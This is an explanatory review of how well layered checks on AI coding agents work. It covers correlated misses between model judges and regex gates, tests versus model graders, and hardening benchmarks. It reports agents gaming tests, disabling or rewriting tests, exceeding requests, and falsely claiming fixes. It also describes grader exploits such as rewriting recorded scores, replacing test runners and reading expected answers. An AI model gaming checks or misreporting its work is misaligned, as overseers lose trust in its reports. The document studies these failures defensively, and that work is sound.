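How much this matters depends on how many faults the checks all miss in practice. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda from November, says a key unanswered question is whether the protection layers around agents fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

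### Programs that failed together

Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if different teams make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

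About half of the 45 faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment occurred in more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Students from different universities also made some of the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that common faults may be especially likely to survive testing because compilers and ordinary tests catch the more random ones. Similarly, when an agent revises its work until every check passes, the faults that remain are the ones that all the checks miss.

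*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 entry tests. In a run of one million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs used the wrong circle to decide whether three points fit inside a given radius, a mistake that appeared across languages and agent systems.

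Redundancy still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues simulated majority votes for every possible group of three programs. The average fell from 387 failures for one program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 tests, but no group failed more than 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one member made, but if two members made the same mistake, they outvoted the program that was right.

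### Models that make the same mistakes

Correlated errors also appear when models answer questions or judge work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made the same errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overrated weaker models, because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

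Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would choose the same wrong answers more often than random guessers. Whatever the cause, shared errors make one model less useful for checking another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of judge, called a decision model, so combining the two gained little. Part of that agreement could come from flaws in the human ratings used to decide what counted as an error.

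*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on layered checks. It tested a set of 174 regexes and four model judges as gates that inspect an agent's proposed actions before they run. The main test used 560 actions that a gate should block, such as deleting a production database.

Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The regexes missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but only 1.3% got past both the regexes and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

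Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two Claude judges, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge was worth about a third of an independent layer. Counting a referral to a human as a miss, any two judges were worth 1.2–1.4 layers, while the regexes and one judge were worth 1.9–2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made no clear difference.

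A check's accuracy when used alone did not reliably predict how many more errors it would catch when added to other checks. Extra regexes for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. Monperrus, who wants agents to replace most human review, proposes requiring several reviewing agents to agree, but concedes that models may share blind spots. Going by Yang's figures, adding a reviewer that works differently would help more than adding another model that reads the same text.

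Yang's data don't prove that the regexes and judges fail independently, and nobody was trying to evade the gates. Developers had also tuned the regexes on many of the test actions. On a separate set covering areas the regexes weren't designed for, such as cloud permissions and package supply chains, they missed 53% of the faults. At that miss rate, the regexes would add limited protection even if they failed independently of the judges.

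### How extra protection can backfire

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra protection can make a system less secure, at a time when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He described three problems, and Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives examples of each. The first is a common cause that disables several safeguards at once. A DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but they all ran through one part of the fuselage, and an accident there destroyed them together. The second is shirked responsibility. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft without noticing switches that were apparently upside down, perhaps because each relied on the others. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Norman says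 that drivers with seat belts drive faster.

There is good evidence that agents' errors share common causes, but much weaker evidence that agents shirk. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave models the conclusions of simulated peers who agreed on a wrong answer. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on problems based on SWE-bench fell from 100% to 23%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the peers' answer. GPT-5.4 had often reached the right answer in its reasoning before giving the wrong one, which looks more like conformity than shirking.

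Shirking would mean that an agent tests its work less carefully because it expects someone else to check it later. Researchers could test for this fairly easily by telling half the agents that a reviewer will inspect their work and comparing how many tests each group runs. Nobody seems to have tested for overcompensation either, which might mean that an agent attempts riskier changes because it expects a gate to catch any damage.

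In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) objected that nobody had measured the strength of the effects Sagan described. In one of Sagan's examples, a guard starts out 75% effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the force does much better and never collapses. If the cut is 5%, adding guards soon makes the force almost fully effective. The same uncertainty applies to agents, but experiments with agents are much easier to run than experiments with guards at power stations.

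A fourth problem, from Norman, is that the most dedicated workers will defeat security measures that stop them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door. Agents game checks in a similar way, and often did so in *ImpossibleBench*, where no honest solution could pass the tests. Every extra check that wrongly rejects good work creates more situations like that.

### What verification added to Leni

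A system can improve a great deal even if its checks contribute little. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) evaluated Leni, a commercial AI business analyst, mainly on SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of 400 spreadsheet tasks. Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of the company that makes Leni, and the paper discloses that the company's own team ran the evaluation.

| System | Tasks correct |
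|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a three-line prompt | 80.25% |
| The same model with Leni's prompts and scaffold | 89.75% |
| The full system, with separate verification | 91.25% |

Verification contributed only 1.5 of the 11 points. After Claude edits and saves a spreadsheet, the office program LibreOffice recalculates every formula. A small model trained for the job then compares the results with the request and reports any discrepancies for Claude to fix. Without the recalculation, Claude couldn't see a wrong result, because the software it uses to write formulas doesn't compute them.

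The verification step ran on 397 spreadsheet tasks, of which 40 had errors. The verifier flagged eight of the 40 (a catch rate of 20%), and Claude repaired six of those eight (a fix rate of 75%), so verification removed 15% of the errors. It raised no false alarms on the 357 correct spreadsheets.

Dastidar also gives a formula that accounts for damage. If p is the success rate before checking, c the catch rate, r the fix rate, f the false alarm rate and b the chance that a false alarm leads the agent to break correct work, then

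gain = (1 − p)cr − pfb

With p at about 0.9, the first term is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.015. If every false alarm broke a correct spreadsheet, a false alarm rate of 1.7% would cancel this gain. Catching and fixing the 32 missed errors would add eight percentage points, while fixing the two that the verifier caught but Claude couldn't repair would add only half a point.

Checking may have added more than 1.5 points. The 89.75% version already had the model validate its own work, so checks could also explain some of its 9.5-point lead over the 80.25% score. That score came from a public leaderboard, so prompts, tools and other differences could also have contributed to the gap.

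When the company replaced the trained verifier with the model that had written the spreadsheet, rescues fell from six to two. Dastidar attributes the drop to the original verifier's independence and specialisation. But the company ran this comparison only once, and a difference of four tasks could be due to chance. It also didn't test a strong model from another company, one that hadn't written the spreadsheet, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from independence and how much from special training.

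### Reviewers compared with extra attempts

A reviewer uses computing that could have gone to another attempt at the code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies on improving the quality of AI-written code, then reports a controlled test of ten techniques. To account for the computing each technique uses, the test gave them all the same number of model calls, set at four, eight or sixteen. One technique paired a coding model with a reviewer agent. The main comparison was best-of-n, which generates several candidates and keeps the highest-ranked one. The ranking relied largely on a static analyser, a program that looks for problems in code without running it.

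The result for the reviewer agent doesn't depend on which tool gave the feedback. Kadam compared the methods on code complexity, ratings from two model judges and two security benchmarks, none of which best-of-n had used for ranking. Best-of-n matched or beat the reviewer agent in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. Much of the improvement that earlier studies attributed to reviewers may therefore have come from the extra computation.

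Feeding the analyser's findings back to the coding model in a loop clearly beat best-of-n only on the number of problems reported by the analyser, which was also the source of the feedback. A model judge rated the loop's code lower for every model tested. The loop also lowered one model's score on HumanEval+ by 9.94 percentage points, even though its changes had to pass public tests. Some of that loss may be specific to HumanEval+, because no technique clearly changed correctness on programming contests held after the models' training.

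Kadam then tested 66 published techniques on one model. Of these, 51 improved the quality they targeted compared with a single attempt. Only one was clearly better than best-of-n, which could easily be luck among 66 techniques, and 22 were worse. Only 70 of the 628 studies had measured any quality beyond the one they targeted, so most couldn't have detected a technique that improved one quality and damaged another.

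These results don't rule out gains from reviewers that find new evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the critic ran the agent's work and cost much less than a second full attempt, but the researchers didn't test what the agents could have done with the extra money.

### Spotify's coding agents

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a stack of checks used on thousands of software components. While it works, the agent can call a verification tool that selects the right formatting, build and test checks for the component. Regexes extract the important error messages so that the agent doesn't have to read pages of output. All the relevant checks run again before the agent opens a pull request, and it can't open one if any check fails.

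Spotify runs a model judge after the build and test checks and gives it the original request and the changes. It added the judge because some agents did more than they were asked to, such as refactoring code or disabling unreliable tests. A test suite can't easily catch that, since disabling a test may be what allows the suite to pass. The judge looks for a different kind of fault from the build and test checks, so it is more useful than another check of whether the code runs.

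Spotify reports that its judge vetoes about a quarter of sessions, and that the agent corrects its course in half of those cases. The most common reason for a veto is that the agent did work outside the request. Spotify had not formally evaluated the judge when it published these figures.

The veto rate therefore doesn't measure how many errors the judge prevented. A judge that wrongly rejected good work as often as GPT-4o did with Jin and Chen's shortest prompt would veto a quarter of sessions even if every change was good. The number of recoveries doesn't measure it either, because an agent could satisfy a mistaken judge by removing something useful. Spotify could estimate how many errors the judge prevented by having engineers review a random sample of vetoed and approved changes without seeing the verdicts.

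### Why the reported gains differ

Gains vary partly because agents fail at different rates without checks, so checks that remove fairly similar shares of the errors may produce very different gains. On Leni's spreadsheets, about 10% of tasks had errors, so removing 15% of those errors added 1.5 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' Terminal-Bench trial, unassisted agents failed about 43% of tasks. Removing 15% of those failures would add 6.5 points, and the critics added 5.9–9.5.

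An added check's catch rate also depends on which checks the system already has. A reviewer may find many faults in untested code but few in code that has passed a good test suite. Similarly, Yang's extra regexes found nothing new after three judges. A team considering another check can run it on bugs that escaped the existing ones, and on good changes to see how many it wrongly rejects.

The measured gain also depends on the comparison. Leni's gain is 11 points over a bare model, but 1.5 points over the full product without its final verification step. Kadam's comparison with best-of-n is stricter because it tests whether the technique is a better use of the same computing. Success rates can also differ when a tool scores work that it helped to revise.

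Chance can also produce gains, especially small ones. Dastidar treats differences below about three points as unresolved, which would normally include Leni's 1.5-point gain. But the evidence for that gain is somewhat better than its size suggests, because the records show which six spreadsheets the verifier flagged and Claude then repaired.

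## Whether tests, graders or the model should have the final say

A scaffold with both tests and a model reviewer needs a rule for when the tests pass but the reviewer objects, and for when the tests fail on code the reviewer considers correct. Two systems from 2026 handle these disagreements in opposite ways.

### Tests decide and the reviewer advises

*ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding scaffold in which only tests can accept a program. A planner chooses an algorithm, a generator writes the code, a reviewer lists possible faults, and an evaluator runs the code against tests. If a test fails, the generator gets the error output and can retry up to twice.

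The reviewer has no vote because a confidently wrong reviewer blocked correct code early in development. Deekshith and colleagues also cite JudgeSense, a benchmark of 13 model graders. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed 8.5–61.3% of verdicts, depending on the grader. But those verdicts were about the coherence of text, not the correctness of code, and the two papers share an author.

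Removing the reviewer's vote stopped it from blocking good code, but may also have left it with no effect on the results. The scaffold solved 76.7% of 30 textbook problems with or without the reviewer. In the published algorithm, the reviewer's findings never reach the generator, so they couldn't have improved the code. We therefore can't infer much from this result about a reviewer whose findings the generator can use.

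A model also writes the tests if a problem comes without them. If that fails, the evaluator checks only that the program runs without an error. The experiments never used either fallback, because every problem came with tests and an exact description, both of which many real requests lack.

### Test results as evidence for a grader

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) gives the final decision to a model grader. Its benchmark, from the data company Surge AI, contains 60 tasks written by senior engineers. The requests are deliberately vague, such as "Make this faster", and each task has a hidden rubric. The grader reads the record of the run, then inspects and runs the code. For 44 of the tasks, it also receives the output of tests or similar checks, "as evidence, never as a score".

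An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious categories, and 54% of those criteria don't concern whether the code works. In one task, the user asked for a way to let donors split a donation between charities. The application could already do this, and the rubric required the agent to point that out and ask what the user needed. Claude Opus 5.5 built the feature instead, and 267 tests passed. In another task, Opus repaired more of a fraud dataset than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but failed because it said it had fixed the labels when known problems remained.

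This design depends on how accurate the grader is. On five tasks, three candidate graders each agreed with a software engineer on 85–86% of 293 verdicts, about as often as a second engineer did. These figures may be too high, because when all three graders agreed, the engineers saw their shared verdict before giving their own. GPT-6 Sol, the grader Surge AI uses, wasn't one of the three.

The strict pass rule also magnifies the grader's mistakes. Tasks have about six serious criteria on average. If the grader wrongly failed 3% of them, and these errors were independent, it would reject about one flawless attempt in six. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts, and some of its failures may be grading errors of this kind.

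The benchmark grades each attempt once and doesn't let the agent retry. If a team used the same grader to decide whether to accept work, and let the agent retry after each rejection, the agent would have many more chances to get bad work past it.

### Both designs on the date-parser job

The table shows what each design would probably do with the date parser.

| Situation | Tests decide | Grader decides |
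|---|---|---|
| The parser is right but the help page is unchanged | Accepts the work | Rejects it, if the grader compares the work with the request |
| The work is right but the model wrongly demands support for month names | Accepts the work | Rejects it |
| A mistyped test requires 5 April and the parser correctly returns 3 April | Rejects the work | Can accept it |
| The parser is wrong and the agent blames the failing test | Rejects the work | May believe the agent |
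| The agent rewrites the test to match a wrong parser | Accepts the work, if it runs the agent's copy | Rejects it, if the grader notices the edit |

*ExecuGraph*'s design suits requests that the tests cover almost completely. The grader can assess what the tests don't cover, but it can also dismiss a real test failure.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval, so the grader can't excuse a failed test. But a parser test with a typo would then block every correct parser, so the agent would also need a way to stop and report the faulty test. A similar option reduced gaming in *ImpossibleBench*.

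### Use a mechanical check wherever one exists

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) advises, "Wherever a deterministic check exists, use it." A deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same work. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) ranks exact checks first, then written rules, then slow evidence such as deployment results, then model judges, and finally human approval. It considers only exact checks and written rules strong enough to run unattended.

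The best argument for giving tests the final say is that they can inspect the result directly and can't be persuaded. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents on desktop applications, a mechanical checker agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge agreed with them on 95. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the mistake is hard to see in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cells can easily detect it. Part of the checker's advantage therefore came from better evidence, and a model that could read the same cells might have done nearly as well.

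It can also be hard to tell which questions a mechanical check can settle. A regex can confirm that the help page contains "DD/MM/YYYY", but not that a customer will understand the page. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gave models 73 rules for a credit agent and asked which ones software could settle. Every model leaned towards classifying rules that needed judgement as ones software could settle. Only 24 of the rules needed judgement, so the exact rates of this error are very uncertain, but it would be unwise to let a model make this decision alone.

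A fair test of using mechanical checks wherever possible would give a mechanical check and a model grader equal access to the finished work, and let agents revise their work against each. If blind reviewers preferred the work the grader accepted, even on tasks with a good mechanical check, that would be evidence against the policy.

### Rely on the model and remove scaffolding

Developers often design a scaffold to compensate for a particular model's weaknesses, and parts of it can become useless or harmful when the model improves. This happened to the evaluator in the Anthropic engineer's scaffold for building applications. On CORE-Bench, a less restrictive scaffold helped Opus 4.5 but not Opus 4.1.

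Deekshith and colleagues also found that simpler scaffolds did at least as well. Removing the planner raised the success rate from 76.7% to 80.0%. A single generator that could retry after failed tests solved 83.3%, using about a seventh as many tokens as the full system. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the main model was small, but the extra agents didn't clearly improve results enough to justify the extra tokens.

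*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, gives a more general reason: more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. On the date-parser job, for example, nobody has said what to do when an account has no country. A developer can add a rule for that, but can't anticipate every such case.

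Dastidar's formula for the gain from checking shows when a check stops being worthwhile. The gain is zero when the agent's success rate without the check is

p = cr / (cr + fb)

If a check has a catch rate (c) of 0.5, a fix rate (r) of 0.8, a false alarm rate (f) of 0.05 and a 0.5 chance (b) that a false alarm does damage, it raises the success rate of an agent that succeeds 60% of the time by 14.5 percentage points. With the same values, the check makes no net difference for an agent that succeeds about 94% of the time, and it lowers the success rate of one that succeeds 97% of the time by about one point.

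Agents are still far below that level on many tasks, as the *sudo L7* scores show. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still found sizeable gains from independent review on Terminal-Bench. What a developer removes also matters. *ExecuGraph* kept its tests in every version, so its results support removing a planner, not letting the model approve its own work. The evidence for letting models approve code is much weaker. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, models judging finished code were right only 53% of the time.

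A team could test this position each time it adopts a new model, by running the model with and without independent checks and having reviewers look for faults without knowing which work was checked. If the unchecked work continued to have more faults than the checked work as models improved, that would be strong evidence against removing the checks.

### Keep rebuilding the checks

The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays effective as the agent improves, so developers must keep improving their checks. The team says a check should be easy to run at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and hard to fool, but that most methods meet only two of these criteria. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they cover little of what the user wants. Model judges are also easy to run at scale and cover more than tests, but a stronger model can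 learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers cover more than tests and are hard to fool, but they can't review every training run.

The Qwen team regularly updates its monitor and cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every interesting question about what other programs do. The theorem rules out a checker that works perfectly on every program, but developers usually have to check only one program at a time, and they can require the agent to write it so that it is easy to check.

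Formal proof checkers are an exception to Qwen's claim, because a more capable model can't get them to accept a wrong proof. The claim is more convincing for checks that approximate what a person wants. Researchers could test it by training increasingly capable models against one unchanged check and auditing samples of the work that check accepts. If the share of bad work didn't rise as the models became more capable, constantly rebuilding the check would be hard to justify.

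### Agents that aim at a good evaluation

Improving a check may not be enough if the agent is trying to defeat it. In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against building agents whose goal is a high rating from a grader. Suppose an AI proposes plans for making diamonds and a grader rates them. If the AI's goal is the highest possible rating, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and a more capable AI will find them more easily. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an AI as capable as the one proposing the plans.

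Turner compares two children. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, so he benefits from deceiving her. The other wants to work hard and has no such reason to deceive her, although he may still misjudge how best to do it. The argument is about what the agent wants, not whether developers train it with grades. Rewarding an agent for passing tests might make it care about passing tests or about working code.

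Critics reply that developers can't simply choose what an agent will care about. If developers accidentally reward some pictures of diamonds along with real diamonds, the agent may learn to value the pictures and pursue them just as effectively. The human and the agent together still have a Goodhart problem, because the agent is optimising something other than what the human wanted.

Turner's side answers that if an agent aims for good evaluations, developers must both instill that aim and build a grader the agent can't exploit. If the agent values diamonds directly, they only have to instill the right aim. Turner's side adds that an agent with slightly wrong values has no particular reason to make the error worse. The critics respond that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit it, and that a capable agent pursuing slightly wrong values can do great damage.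 The two sides disagree largely about which kind of error does more harm in practice.

Coding agents can't settle who should have the final say, because their behaviour doesn't reliably reveal what they value. But developers can avoid making it the agent's goal to pass the check. In Microsoft's data-table experiment, agents left fewer parts of the library faulty when their instructions played down the tests than when the instructions were looser.

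### Proving that a task is contradictory

Some gaming can be prevented by finding tasks that no honest agent could pass. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for contradictions between a request and its tests before an agent starts. One model reads the request and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A second model translates the tests into Lean, and a third matches each test to the relevant part of the specification. Lean then checks a proof that no program can satisfy both:

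¬∃f [Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)]

The specification requires 3 April, but the mistyped date test requires 5 April. No program can return both, so the conflict is easy to prove. Translating the request and the tests into Lean correctly is harder, and Lean can't check the translation. In a manual audit of 60 proofs, 52 used faithful translations.

Biyani and Dvijotham tested the method on 349 SWE-bench tasks with deliberately altered tests. The table compares it with a model judge that took a majority vote of five verdicts. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

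| | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions found | 57.0% (51.1% with a proof) | 60.2% |
| Contradictions missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard missed far fewer contradictions because it returned "inconclusive" on about a third of the tasks, not because it found more of them. An inconclusive result is still useful, since a developer can look at the task before giving it to an agent. SpecGuard also cost less, at $0.26 per task compared with $0.84 for the judge.

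If only 20 of 1,000 tasks were contradictory, SpecGuard would flag about 11 of them, along with 59 sound tasks. Also holding back tasks with inconclusive results would catch about 18 of the 20, but would delay roughly a quarter of the sound tasks.

Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub projects, SpecGuard found nine and proved eight of those, missed one, and was inconclusive on twelve. It can't help when the tests are merely incomplete, like the suite whose only British date is 25/12/2026, because they don't contradict the request.

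### Attacking checks before agents do

Developers can also look for ways to pass a check without doing the work, then block them. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) did this for a benchmark of 69 long programming projects. Attacks on early versions of their graders succeeded by changing the recorded score, replacing the program that ran the tests, or reading the expected answers. On one encryption task, code that stored earlier outputs appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, while the reference solution ran 38 times faster.

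The graders now change the inputs on every timed run, which makes stored outputs useless. They also rebuild each program from its source in a separate environment, where the agent's code can't read the answers or write the score. Zeng and colleagues show that these defences block attacks that used to work, but nobody can be sure of having found every attack.

BenchJack, a tool by Wang and colleagues, uses coding agents to inspect a benchmark, list its weaknesses and build a working exploit. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. Common flaws included letting the agent and the grader share an environment, leaving answers where the agent could reach them, and trusting results that the agent's code could alter. The audit tested what a determined attacker could do, so it doesn't measure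 how often ordinary agents game these benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues then alternated attacks and repairs on four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, and reached zero on two benchmarks within three rounds of repairs. BenchJack carried out the attacks, so a different attacker might still find exploits.

Repairing a check can also make it reject honest work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) therefore combines repeated attacks and repairs with checks that protect legitimate solutions. It begins by copying only the expected outputs into a fresh environment for grading. On the date-parser job, the developer would copy over the parser and the help page, then run an untouched set of tests. The agent could no longer pass by editing a test, but it could still write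 special cases for the test dates, so the developer would have to vary those too.
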